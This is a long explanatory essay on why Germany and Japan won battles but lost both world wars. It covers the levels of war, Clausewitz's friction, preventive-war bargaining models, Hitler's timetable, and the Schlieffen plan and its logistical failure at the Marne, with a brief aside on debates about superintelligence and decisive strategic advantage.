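# Operational brilliance and strategic defeat: Germany and Japan in the two world wars

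## The two wars, the levels of war and the argument drawn from them

Germany lost both world wars, and Japan lost the second as Germany's ally. Each country opened with victories that officers still study, some against opponents who looked as strong or stronger on paper, but both surrendered unconditionally in 1945. Historians have asked ever since how armed forces that fought so well were completely defeated.

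In the First World War (1914–1918), Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria fought France, Russia and Britain. Japan was on the Allied side but did little of the fighting. The United States joined the Allies in April 1917, after German submarines began sinking merchant ships without warning. Russia left the war after its revolutions of 1917, but by the autumn of 1918 Germany was exhausted and asked for an armistice.

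The Second World War in Europe began on 1 September 1939, when Germany under Adolf Hitler invaded Poland. Britain and France declared war in response. By the end of June 1940 Germany had overrun Poland, Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France, and only Britain and its empire fought on. The Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939 and kept supplying it with oil and food until the day Germany invaded in June 1941. Japan, at war in China since 1937, attacked the United States in December 1941, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. From then on the Axis (Germany, Italy and Japan) faced a coalition of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States with about twice its economic output.

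The campaigns that matter most for the argument are these:

- **August–September 1914:** Germany advances through Belgium into France, and the French and British stop it at the river Marne, near Paris.
- **March–July 1918:** Germany launches its last great offensives in France.
- **May–June 1940:** Germany defeats France in six weeks.
- **June–December 1941:** Germany invades the Soviet Union (Operation Barbarossa) and fails in front of Moscow.
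- **December 1941–spring 1942:** Japan strikes the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and conquers most of South-East Asia.
- **June 1942:** Japan loses four aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway.
- **1942–1945:** American submarines and aircraft destroy Japan's merchant fleet, while the Japanese navy seeks one great battle to decide the war.

### Three levels of war

Military writers divide war into three levels by scale. The tactical level covers single engagements, such as a battalion taking a village or a squadron sinking a ship. At the operational level, commanders combine battles and movements into a campaign. At the strategic level, a state matches its military means to its political aims, and decides whom to fight and when to stop. Gross (2012), in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army in the World War Era*, describes the operational level as the link between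 tactics and strategy, and warns that armies with different traditions draw the boundaries in different places. In a review of his book on the subject, the Australian Army Research Centre quotes his tighter definition, "the leadership of large formations in a theater of war".

An invented case shows how a country can win at the tactical and operational levels and still lose at the strategic level. A hill state, Varn, wants the port of its neighbour Ostrel. On the first night a Varn battalion takes a river bridge, losing forty men while the defenders lose two hundred, which is a tactical win. Varn's staff has picked that bridge and two others so that the columns crossing them will meet behind Ostrel's army and cut its railway. Within three weeks 60,000 of Ostrel's soldiers surrender, which is an operational win. But the road to the third bridge ran through a neutral country, which now enters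 the war and closes the sea to Varn's shipping. Ostrel's government sails to an island and refuses to negotiate. Varn holds a port that no ship can use, has fuel for eight months, and has no plan for forcing a peace. Two years later it hands back the port and cedes a province. Varn's soldiers fought well and its columns arrived on time, but its strategy failed because it chose badly whom to fight and never settled how the war was to end.

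### Friction, fog and the culminating point

Even a war with a sensible aim can be carried out badly. The usual term for what goes wrong is friction, which the Prussian general Clausewitz used in *On War*, published in 1832, the year after his death, for whatever makes real war differ from war on paper. He describes a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by post-horse on a good road. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones, then meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and is glad to reach a miserable lodging. No single obstacle was serious. Friction is worse in an army because any one person can hold up the rest, and rain may turn a battalion's three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A commander's strong will can overcome friction, but the effort "crushes the obstacles, but certainly the machine along with them". Clausewitz adds that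 a general must know friction, which he thought nobody could learn from theory, in order to overcome it where he can and to avoid expecting a precision that it rules out.

Fog of war concerns what a commander can know, whereas friction concerns what his army can carry out. Clausewitz never used the phrase "fog of war", as The Bulwark's *The ‘Fog of War’ Is No Excuse* points out, but he estimated that three-quarters of the things on which a commander must base his actions are uncertain. He also observed that new information can leave a commander more uncertain than before, because it arrives piecemeal, and each piece tends to shake his confidence in the plan without being enough to justify a new one. Chance adds to the uncertainty, but Clausewitz treated it separately because some of the things that upset a plan are impossible to find out beforehand.

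The culminating point is the moment when an attacker has become too weak to gain by going on. Attackers lose strength as they advance because they must hold the ground they have taken and guard the road behind them, they lose men to battle and sickness, and they move away from their own depots. The defender may weaken even faster, but Clausewitz thought that rare. In his account, the attacker gives up troops now for territory he can trade away at the peace table, and the exchange is worthwhile if peace comes while he is still the stronger. Most attacks instead reach a point where the remaining force can just about defend itself and wait for peace. If the attacker goes past that point, the counterattack is usually harder than the original attack. The point is hard to see because the commander can't measure either side's strength well, and since he came for territory, he always has a reason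 to take a little more.

### The charge of strategic failure

Several writers argue that Germany and Japan fought well but made poor strategic choices, though they do not fully agree with one another. Newland (2005), in *Victories Are Not Enough*, a monograph for the US Army War College, was responding to American enthusiasm for German military practice. Between 1945 and 1954 the US Army had German officers write up their campaigns, down to the use of dogs, and American doctrine borrowed freely from German practice. Newland accepts that the Germans excelled at the tactical and operational levels, but argues that a country squanders victories in the field if its leaders have not set aims it can achieve. He lists four faults that lasted from about 1870 to 1945. German planners relied on a short war because they doubted that Germany could sustain a long one, but both world wars were long. Governments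 failed to set attainable goals. The General Staff, the body of trained officers that planned and directed the army's campaigns, made national policy instead. And once a war had begun, Germany stopped using diplomacy and economic pressure.

Most of this predates Hitler, which matters because German generals after 1945 put much of the blame on him. Newland traces the trouble to the three short wars of 1864–1871 in which the chancellor Otto von Bismarck united Germany. The officers credited their victories to the army's speed and perhaps never saw how much they owed to Bismarck's policy. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of staff after whom the 1914 plan is named, wrote admiringly about Cannae, where Hannibal of Carthage surrounded and destroyed a Roman army, though Newland notes that Hannibal lost the war.

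Gross, a historian at the German armed forces' research office, sees the celebrated skill as a response to weakness. Germany lay between likely enemies who together had more men and material. Its generals believed they could not win a war of attrition, one decided by which side can replace its losses for longer. So they built a doctrine of rapid attack, meant to destroy the enemy's army near the border before the enemy could make full use of its greater resources. Gross calls it an emergency solution and "the war of the poor man", an operational method for a strategic problem. Germany sought mastery of the continent, which, in the words of his abstract, it was "too weak to acquire, but insufficiently wise to avoid". He also disagrees with Newland about where the skill lay, crediting the successes mainly to soldiers and officers in the field units and less to the planners above them.

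Gross writes that after the defeat of 1918 the officers concluded that the doctrine was right and that the men applying it had failed. In an essay on HistoryNet, the military historian Williamson Murray describes how they reached that conclusion. In the 1920s the German army had 57 committees study the tactical lessons of the war, which they did honestly, but the army never examined the strategic and political lessons. Doing so would have meant admitting its own responsibility for the defeat.

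Record (2017), in *Ends, Means, Ideology, and Pride*, extends the charge to Japan and Italy. He argues that the Axis was doomed by the combination of inferior resources and strategic incompetence, meaning that its leaders never limited their ambitions to what their forces could achieve. He attributes much of this incompetence to racial ideology, which led Germany and Japan to overrate themselves and underrate their enemies.

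This argument risks being circular. A losing state's strategy failed almost by definition, so blaming the strategy explains the defeat only if a better course was open. Record names one. In May 1941 Hitler dominated the continent, with the Soviet Union as a supplier, and could have stopped there. Record thinks Germany would then almost certainly have prevailed. He also prints an objection from another historian, Douglas Peifer, who doubts it because Roosevelt was already set on entering the war, Germany had no means of forcing Britain to settle, and the American atomic bomb was on its way. If Peifer is right, the last good moment to stop came before May 1941 or never came, and resources must explain more of the defeat.

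Historians also disagree about how fixed the outcome was. Murray (2011), in *The Problem of German Military Effectiveness, 1900–1945*, gives Germany only the slightest chance of victory in either war. He dates the point of no return to the Marne in the first and Moscow in the second, and thinks that German competence then put off defeat for four more years, at horrendous cost to everyone. Record writes "I resist being a determinist when it comes to war outcomes", and judges that Germany had a real chance against the Soviet Union while Japan had none against the United States. He and Newland were writing to instruct American officers, which may have given them a reason to dwell on mistakes, since officers can learn more from those than from steel output.

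### Three explanations and why the difference matters

Three different explanations run through these accounts, often within one paragraph.

One explanation is material limits. The Axis had too few people and factories and too little oil, and no way of fighting would have made up the difference. The historian Phillips Payson O'Brien makes the strongest form of this argument, claiming that the Second World War had no decisive battles and was decided by production and by the Allies' success in destroying Axis equipment before it reached the front. Record, who reports this view, thinks it ridiculous as an account of the war in the east. On a material explanation, a cleverer German command would still have been defeated, only later or with fewer losses, and better judgment could have helped only by preventing the decision to go to war.

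Another explanation is that the attackers misjudged their opponents. Hitler expected the Soviet state to collapse in a single summer, and Japanese leaders expected Americans to tire of a distant war. These were factual errors, and a less prejudiced observer could have avoided at least some of them, so better judgement would have helped a great deal here. This explanation depends partly on the material one, because underrating a weak enemy does little harm.

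The remaining candidate is uncertainty that no one could have removed. If a campaign depended on weather, a lost message or one commander's nerve, its result is poor evidence of anyone's skill, whether it was won or lost. It is unclear how much uncertainty is of this kind. Clausewitz thought that the fog of war called for "a fine and penetrating mind" to search out the truth, so he believed that intellect could overcome some of it, though not chance.

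To tell the three apart in a given campaign, one has to ask what the attackers knew when they decided, what they could have found out, and whether knowing it would have changed the result. Japan's navy, for example, forecast American shipbuilding quite accurately and went to war anyway, so its decision is hard to attribute to ignorance.

The sorting also matters for a present-day argument about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that some writers have argued that whoever builds it first could take over the world through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others combined. The German record looks like a counter-example, because the German army outfought its enemies for years and they still wore it down. Perhaps intelligence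 alone could not overcome numbers and friction either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a related point about material limits, noting that even if a superintelligence designed a complete missile defence, the speed of building it might still depend on the factories a country already had. Scholars of international security are also cautious. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects the country that first builds AI of general ability to gain a military advantage, but treats the exact nature of that advantage as an open question. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, distrusts the excitement, partly because definitions of such AI range from human-level ability to a new form of life. The relevance of the German and Japanese cases depends on why those countries lost. A shortage of oil or steel would also constrain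 a superintelligence, at least until it found a way round the shortage, whereas contempt for the enemy is an error it might not make.

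## Why Germany attacked when it feared growing weaker

A government may have a reason to attack a stronger coalition, even though doing so looks incompetent and much of the charge of strategic failure against Germany rests on that impression. If a state expects its position to keep getting worse, bad odds today may still be better than the odds it will have in five years. An attack made for this reason is a preventive war. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a state strikes because it thinks an enemy attack is days or weeks away. German leaders made the preventive argument before both world wars, and some of what they said survives.

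### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some peaceful bargain that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, asks why governments that understand this still go to war. One of his answers, known as the commitment problem, is that no court can hold a state to its promises. A rising state may sincerely promise not to press its advantage later, but its rival knows that it will be able to get more once it is stronger. The declining state therefore compares a war now with the terms it will have to accept later.

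On this account, a declining state may attack even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker. The two governments can fight even if they agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly, so war does not require a mistake by either side.

Suppose two states dispute a province that yields 100 a year. The declining state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today. Next year its chance will fall to 10 per cent and stay there. War permanently destroys a tenth of the province's yield, and the winner keeps the rest. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 30 per cent of 90, or 27 a year. If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect 81 a year from a war (90 per cent of 90) and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the declining state at most 19. The declining state therefore does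 better by attacking now, even though it will probably lose.

Both states would do better by permanently splitting the revenue 30 to 70 than by fighting now, which would bring them 27 and 63. But next year the rising state could expect 81 by force, so it would no longer accept 70. It could try to buy off its rival by handing over the whole 100 in the first year. If the rival values next year's money at 95 per cent of this year's, that raises the value of waiting to only about 23 a year, less than the 27 it could get by fighting now. At 90 per cent, waiting is worth 27.1 a year, so the offer is just enough.

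Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition for a model of this kind. Let d be the share of the prize that war destroys, and Δ the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. A patient declining state will attack if

Δ(1 − d) > d

In the example the left side is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the right side is 0.1. The current odds do not appear in the condition at all. What counts is how far they are about to fall and how much the war will cost, as a few variations show:

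| Chance of winning now | Chance later | Share destroyed | Fight now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | one tenth | 27 | 19 | attack |
| 30% | 20% | one tenth | 27 | 28 | wait |
| 70% | 60% | one tenth | 63 | 64 | wait |
| 30% | 10% | one third | 20 | 40 | wait |

A state in the first row chooses sensibly and still loses seven times in ten, so its defeat does not prove that the decision was foolish. The last row, which matters just as much for the world wars, shows that only an enormous fall in a state's odds of winning can justify a very destructive war. A state that starts at 30 per cent cannot justify such a war this way, because its odds cannot fall that far.

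Fearon's own version allows for war in more cases, because it treats the damage from war as a single loss, c, instead of a lasting one. If p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the weight the declining state gives next year relative to this one, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². As δ approaches one, the right side approaches zero, so a very patient state would fight over almost any decline. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that the damage lasts.

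### Russia and the decision of 1914

German generals had been asking for a preventive war long before 1914. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) records requests from the elder Moltke, then chief of the General Staff, in 1875 and 1887. Schlieffen made another in 1905, which is probably why he lost his post. The politicians turned them all down. From about 1910 German intelligence reported that Russia could mobilise faster, which undermined the plan to beat France first and then turn east. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much chance of winning.

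On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned his senior commanders after learning from his ambassador in London that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. *The “War Council” (December 1912)* gives the diary account of Müller, the chief of the Kaiser's naval cabinet. The younger Moltke, chief of the General Staff, said, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Tirpitz, the navy minister, wanted to postpone a major war by eighteen months. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany was short of money and its opponents could arm faster.

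The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders went to war in pursuit of world power. Historians who follow him treat this meeting as strong evidence, pointing out that eighteen months after December 1912 was June 1914. Müller's diary supports them less than the timing suggests. He wrote that the meeting had "almost no results", and complained that Moltke had not drawn the obvious conclusion that Germany should send Russia or France an ultimatum that would start the war and put the blame on them. Fischer also relied on the annexations that the chancellor's office listed in September 1914, but a government already at war and expecting to win may want things it would not have gone to war for.

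Fearon applies his model to the same decision. A stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders feared that this would break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's one dependable ally. They could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint. Yet Fearon doubts that fear of decline alone produced the war. In July 1914 German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would stand aside while Austria dealt with Serbia, and the foreign secretary, Jagow, dismissed Russian warnings in advance as "some blustering". Fearon thinks fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who holds that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war.

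Dale Copeland disagrees, arguing in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that leading military powers start major wars when they expect a steep decline, and that German leaders brought on the war in 1914 deliberately. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), agrees that closing windows of opportunity cause wars but thinks leaders often imagine or exaggerate them. Before 1914 European officers greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, so a temporary lead looked more useful, and a future lag more dangerous, than it was. Jagow's remark fits Levy's reading better than Copeland's, since a government that wanted Russia to fight would hardly have taken comfort in the idea that Russia was bluffing. The remark does not settle the matter, because Moltke and the civilian leaders may have wanted different things.

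Germany's fear of decline had a real basis in Russia's rearmament, but Germany had also done much to weaken its own position. From 1898 it built a battle fleet that took money from the army and made an enemy of Britain. In the 1890s its population was one and a half times France's, but its standing army was smaller because many eligible men were never called up. It passed large army increases only in 1912 and 1913, so higher taxes and wider conscription could have remedied some of the decline that Moltke feared. The timing also fits poorly with a purely preventive explanation, because Germany passed up its best chance against Russia in 1905, when Russia had lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution.

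A further difficulty is that German planners agreed the war would be terribly destructive. They agreed less about its length. *Pre-war Military Planning* (2019), in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, reports research showing that nearly all the military leaders except Schlieffen expected a long war, while the encyclopedia's article on Germany finds that belief in a short one was widespread. Either way, according to the last row of the table, the generals should have preferred to wait.

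Moltke avoided this conclusion by assuming that war was inevitable. If war is coming anyway, Germany will suffer losses whether it fights now or later, so those losses don't affect the choice of when to fight, and any fall in the odds of winning becomes a reason to attack at once. His whole case depended on this assumption, and the evidence for it was poor. His predecessors had urged war in 1875, 1887 and 1905, the politicians had refused, and Germany had remained at peace. 1914-1918-online describes a growing fatalism in the General Staff, which mixed real concern about Russian armaments with the idea of an unavoidable struggle between Germans and Slavs.

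### Hitler's deadline

Hitler set out his own deadline on 5 November 1937, at a conference with his foreign minister and the heads of the armed forces. According to Wright and Stafford's *A Blueprint for World War?*, the commanders had wanted the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament. Hitler used it to explain his foreign policy. His adjutant, Hossbach, wrote up the minutes five days later (*Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*), which historians call the Hossbach memorandum.

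Hitler argued that Germany could not feed itself, and could not rely on imports because Britain dominated the sea routes. He said it therefore needed more farmland, which it could find only in Europe and take only by force. Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, since after that he expected "only a change for the worse". Its new weapons would be going out of date, other countries would have rearmed, and a bad harvest might cause a food crisis that Germany lacked the foreign currency to relieve. He also mentioned that the Nazi movement and its leaders were ageing, which was a concern for the regime more than for the country. He would move against Austria and Czechoslovakia sooner if civil strife or another war tied France down. The war minister and the army's commander replied that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies.

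Hitler's fear that Germany would grow weaker therefore determined only when he attacked. He wanted the land in any case, and no foreign promise of restraint would have satisfied him. This also makes it hard to accept Copeland's extension of his argument to the Second World War, in which the Soviet Union is the rising power that Germany had to stop. In the Hossbach memorandum, the main antagonists are Britain and France, and Hitler thought it more than doubtful that Russia would intervene.

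The war came four years before the earliest of these dates, and historians disagree about why. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that Germany's window of opportunity was closing faster than Hitler had expected. He and the broadcaster Laurence Rees trace the steps in an interview. By 1936 the army had pushed through a programme so large that by 1939 Germany would have to slow it down, stop it or go to war. In the autumn of 1938 the regime planned an air force of 20,000 aircraft, which Tooze thinks would have taken about a third of national output every year in peacetime. Early in 1939 a shortage of resources forced the regime to cut arms production just as Britain began to rearm in earnest. The Germans expected the military balance to be worse for them in 1940–42, and Tooze thinks they were right.

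Britain and France had American industry behind them. Hitler also believed that a Jewish conspiracy based in Washington was directing the opposition to him, so he read American hostility as proof that the United States would join in. Tooze thinks Hitler went to war in September 1939, though the odds looked terrible, because he thought the alternatives were worse. This is the same reasoning as in the worked example, except that one of the inputs, the Jewish conspiracy, was a delusion. In *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, given ten days before the invasion of Poland, he told his generals "We have nothing to lose" and said that the economy could hold out for only a few more years. He was trying to rally doubtful men, so the speech is weaker evidence of what he believed than of what he thought would persuade them.

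Richard Overy, another historian of the German war economy, rejects this account, and a 2022 post on the Axis History Forum, *Richard Overy*, summarises his reply. Overy finds strain in the German economy of 1939 but no crisis, and no document showing that economic pressure drove Hitler into war with the western powers. Hitler expected to be ready to fight them around 1943 and was anxious to avoid war with them until then. It was the Allies who were short of time, because they could not keep up with German arms spending under peacetime conditions. Britain's gold reserves fell by almost half between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war. Hitler's interpreter offers some support for Overy's view. According to The New York Review of Books, he recalled that when Britain entered the war, Hitler sat silent for a while and then asked his foreign minister, "What now?"

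If both are right about the pressures they describe, each side thought it would lose by waiting. The simple model cannot explain this, because two rivals cannot both be losing ground to each other. Powell describes a separate mechanism that fits better, in which a state may prefer one war to paying indefinitely to deter its enemy. In 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to start a war. In 1939, the cost of deterrence was rising for both sides. Joseph Maiolo's history of the arms race, which an ISSF roundtable discusses, goes furthest in stressing such pressures and describes the race as an impersonal force that even Hitler could not escape. That understates Hitler's responsibility, since he had started the race and could have stopped it by giving up his plans for conquest.

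### The need for land

The shortage of land that set Hitler's timetable was doubtful too. In a review of Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction*, the economist Robert Gordon (2009) points out that Germany had 2.1 hectares of farmland per farm worker, against 3.8 in Britain and 12.8 in the United States. Gordon argues that Germany had too many farm workers, not too little land as the Nazis concluded. It had four times as much farmland as Britain but seven times as many people working it, and after 1936 its factories had plenty of jobs for them. Poland had only 1.8 hectares per worker, so annexing it would make the ratio worse unless Germany removed the Poles, which the regime planned to do. Tooze estimates that its scheme for Poland, Belorussia and Ukraine would have driven out 45 million people, most of whom the planners expected to die.

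The American danger was more substantial. Times Higher Education's *Hitler's American dream*, another review of Tooze, reports his argument that Hitler wanted to strike before the United States could intervene decisively, and that American support for Britain then contributed to his decision to invade the Soviet Union. By Gordon's account, the first American appropriation for Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied the Allies, in March 1941 equalled two years of German arms production. By the end of that year Britain had received 5,000 aircraft from the United States, while Germany had obtained 78 from France and the Netherlands.

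Whether Germany counts as a declining state depends on what it is compared with. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) treats Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak states on the rise. Under the models of Fearon and Powell, such states should have kept the peace while they grew stronger. Germany was rising compared with its own position in 1933, but Hitler expected it to fall behind as Britain rearmed and American factories came into play.

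The models also assume that one war settles the balance of power for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) call this kind of explanation incomplete because it does not show how fighting removes the problem that caused the war. Fighting did not remove Germany's problem. In a November 1939 speech quoted in the Nuremberg record (reproduced by PHDN), Hitler told his commanders that for the first time they had to fight on only one front. He used that opportunity to defeat France in 1940. The victory alarmed the United States into rearming on a far larger scale, and by early 1941 Germany depended on raw materials from the Soviet Union, which Hitler did not trust and meant to conquer.

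## The German war plan of 1914 and its failure at the Marne

Fear of a stronger Russia gave the younger Moltke a reason to fight early, but he still needed a way to beat France and Russia together. His plan, adapted from the ideas of his predecessor, Schlieffen, was to send most of the army west, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move the troops east by rail before Russia had brought up its full strength. The plan had failed by 9 September 1914, and historians still argue about why it failed and how much of it was Schlieffen's.

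### Schlieffen's memorandum of 1905

Schlieffen set out his ideas in December 1905, just before he retired, in a memorandum now available in English as *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*. France had fortified its border with Germany from Belfort in the south to Verdun in the north, and he saw little hope in attacking these defences head-on. He proposed to go round their northern end through neutral Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Thirty-five and a half corps would make the sweep (a corps had two divisions, or nearly 30,000 fighting men). Only five would stay in the south, to keep as many French troops as possible busy in Lorraine.

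The right wing would cross Belgium, enter France near Lille and outflank each river line where the French might make a stand. If they held the Oise, or fell back behind the Marne or the Seine, part of the army would march round Paris to the west and south. Schlieffen wanted to drive the French east against the rear of their fortresses and the Swiss border, and destroy them there. If they escaped south, he expected "an endless war".

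Schlieffen acknowledged that Antwerp alone would tie down five reserve corps, perhaps more, and that a dozen other places needed watching. Like Clausewitz, he expected an attacker to weaken as he advanced, and he wrote that at Paris the Germans would find that "we are too weak to continue operations in this direction". He therefore wanted 33½ corps for the final advance, including thirteen to go round Paris and encircle it, but six of those thirteen did not exist. Germany would have to form at least eight new corps from replacement battalions and reservists after mobilisation. He conceded that the railways would limit how many of them could reach the right wing.

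Schlieffen's memorandum contains no forty-day timetable, although 1914-1918-online and many other accounts credit him with one. He did not need one because he was writing about a war with France alone, at a time when Russia was too weak to join in. The historian Terence Holmes traces the six-week figure to remarks Moltke made in May 1914.

### Moltke's changes

By then Russia had recovered, and Moltke had to plan for both enemies. Annika Mombauer describes his changes in a chapter of Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross's *The Schlieffen Plan* (2014). He kept an army in East Prussia, and he put eight corps in Alsace and Lorraine because intelligence reports suggested that the French would attack there. He also decided not to invade the Netherlands, which he called a "windpipe", because he hoped to keep importing goods through Dutch ports if Britain blockaded Germany.

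This decision forced the First and Second Armies, some 600,000 men, to squeeze into Belgium through a gap about twelve miles wide, where the Belgian fortress of Liège stood in the way. Moltke therefore planned to seize Liège by surprise within days of mobilising, if possible before Germany had declared war, which left diplomats almost no time to settle a crisis. In April 1913 the General Staff also dropped its alternative plan for a main attack on Russia, so Germany could then fight Russia only by first invading Belgium and France.

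Moltke used a route designed for a one-front war in a two-front war, with a smaller army. Holmes counts 34 corps in the west in 1914, compared with 48½ in the memorandum.

### The campaign to 9 September

German troops attacked Liège on the night of 5 August and entered the town on the 7th. They needed heavy siege howitzers to reduce the surrounding forts, the last of which held out until the 16th. The main advance began on the 18th. Alexander von Kluck's First Army marched on the outer edge of the wheel, with Karl von Bülow's Second Army beside it. Kluck's men had nearly 400 miles to cover in 42 days, according to *The Schlieffen War Plan* (Petersen, 2008), a thesis by an American logistics officer. They reached Brussels on 20 August and pushed the small British force back from Mons on the 24th. Meanwhile, French attacks in Lorraine and the Ardennes had failed. French losses for August were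 206,515 men, according to a HistoryNet article by Holger Herwig, a historian of the German army.

Moltke took these battles for the decisive victory. Around 25 August he ordered two corps from the right wing to East Prussia, which the Russians had invaded sooner than the Germans expected. He sent the Guard Reserve Corps, from Second Army, and XI Corps, from Third Army. Herwig's article names III and IX Corps instead, but those stayed with Kluck and fought at the Marne. The two corps sent east missed the Marne and also arrived too late for the battle of Tannenberg, which the Germans in East Prussia had already won.

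Joseph Joffre, the French commander, spent the same days repairing his mistake. On 26 August he broke up the army that had failed in Alsace and sent much of it to Paris. Between 31 August and 2 September he took four more corps, an infantry division and a cavalry division from his eastern armies and moved them west by rail behind his own front. He assembled a new army, the Sixth, beside Paris. Herwig contrasts the two commanders. Joffre toured the front by car and, by his own count, dismissed two army commanders, ten corps commanders and 38 division commanders. Moltke stayed at headquarters, first in Koblenz and then in Luxembourg. He thought his generals needed only to know his intentions, which an officer could bring them by word of mouth.

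This loose control mattered most on the right wing. At the start of the war Moltke had put Kluck under Bülow's orders. *Timeline*, a chronology of the campaign, lists this arrangement among the events behind the later failures of command. Moltke released Kluck from Bülow's control on 27 August, and after that nobody near the front coordinated the two armies. At the end of the month Kluck turned south-east to strike the flank of the retreating French and keep in touch with Bülow, which took him east of Paris. Moltke then ordered him to follow behind Bülow's Second Army and guard its flank. Kluck was already ahead of it, and instead of waiting he crossed the Marne with his right flank exposed to Joffre's new army.

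On 5 September the French Sixth Army ran into one of Kluck's corps near the river Ourcq, and the next day the battle spread along the front. Kluck pulled his other corps back over the Marne one by one to fight the Sixth Army, ending with III and IX Corps. Each move widened the gap between his army and Bülow's, until it was about thirty miles wide and covered by little more than cavalry. The British advanced into the gap, and the French Fifth Army turned Bülow's right flank, according to History of War's *First Battle of the Marne, 5-10 September 1914 (France)*.

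By now Moltke had very little contact with either army. On 8 September he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, his head of intelligence, round the front by car. Hentsch carried only spoken instructions, and historians still disagree about whether these allowed him to order a retreat. He found Bülow gloomy that evening. Next morning Bülow learned that the British were crossing the Marne and decided to withdraw. Hentsch drove on to First Army, whose staff believed they were about to beat the French Sixth Army, and told Kluck's chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, that it had to retreat too. Both armies withdrew to the river Aisne and dug in.

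### Supplying the right wing

The retreating men were exhausted, and their horses were in worse condition. An army in 1914 could travel by train where the tracks were intact, but beyond that it had to walk. Petersen puts the needs of one corps at nearly 300 tons a day, much of which had to come by horse-drawn wagon. A wagon normally covered only twelve miles a day. The Belgians and French wrecked railways and bridges as they withdrew, so the German railheads (the last stations that supply trains could reach) fell behind the advancing troops. At the Marne the leading divisions were up to 100 miles ahead of their railheads, as David Stevenson writes in Brewminate's *Supply and Logistics in World War I*.

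This distance mattered because a wagon had to drive back empty before it could load again. For each day of the round trip, a corps needed roughly enough wagons to carry one day's supplies.

| Distance to railhead | Round trip at 12 miles a day | Wagon capacity needed to deliver 300 tons a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 miles | 4 days | 1,200 tons |
| 60 miles | 10 days | 3,000 tons |
| 100 miles | 17 days | 5,000 tons |

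The figures in the table are for a stationary corps. If the corps marches more than twelve miles a day, a loaded wagon leaving the railhead will never catch up with it.

First Army also had to feed 84,000 horses, which Petersen says needed almost two million pounds of fodder a day, or about 24 pounds each. On the longest trip in the table, a pair of horses pulling a one-ton load would eat some 800 pounds, or two-fifths of the load, unless they found food on the way, as the army relied on them to do. According to *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses*, the army took one horse for every four men in 1870 and one for every three by 1914, but it left the fodder to local commanders. Much of the grain in the fields was still green, and horses that ate it fell ill. Roads to the Great War (2020) reports that by the Marne most horses were too weak to keep up, which slowed the guns and left the cavalry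 unable to scout properly.

Lorries were faster, and Germany had them in the field partly because Moltke had set up motor transport companies before the war. The lorries kept ammunition moving, but there were few of them, and about 60 per cent had broken down by the time of the Marne.

Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977) is the best-known study of the subject. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* explains his argument that the invaders could take most of their food from the countryside but not their shells, so they depended on railways that were slow to build and easy to wreck. Yet van Creveld did not blame supply for the defeat, and he found no German unit that lost an engagement for lack of it. He thought the shortages would have hindered the Germans after a victory, because the horses were worn out and only First Army could have repaired its railways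 quickly enough to go on. Petersen goes further and considers logistics the main reason the plan failed. Van Creveld's narrower claim fits the fighting better, since First Army was still attacking on the Ourcq when Hentsch arrived.

The right wing nevertheless grew weaker as it advanced, and its supply wagons had farther to travel. Two reserve corps stayed behind to watch the Belgian army in Antwerp and another besieged Maubeuge, as Schlieffen had foreseen. Meanwhile, the French were falling back towards their own depots and the railways around Paris, so Joffre could move a corps by train while Moltke's men had to march. By Holmes's count, the Germans had 22 corps between Paris and Verdun at the Marne, compared with the 33½ Schlieffen had wanted there. The historian David Stahel thinks the Germans had passed their culminating point before the battle began.

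Adding troops to the right wing would have solved little, because the roads could not bring as many men to Paris as Schlieffen's plan needed. John Keegan calculated that a corps on the march filled about 18 miles of road, and infantry could cover at most 20 miles in a day. The tail of the column would therefore still be near its starting point when the head reached the next camp. There were too few parallel roads for more corps, so adding them would have jammed the existing routes.

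### The Schlieffen school

After the war, a group of former General Staff officers, whom historians call the Schlieffen school, argued that Schlieffen had left a winning plan and that Moltke had ruined it by weakening the right wing. Kuhl wrote around Christmas 1920 that the plan "inevitably would have led to victory" if the army had kept to it. Wilhelm Groener, who had run the army's railways in 1914, and Wolfgang Foerster, later director of the army archive, made similar arguments.

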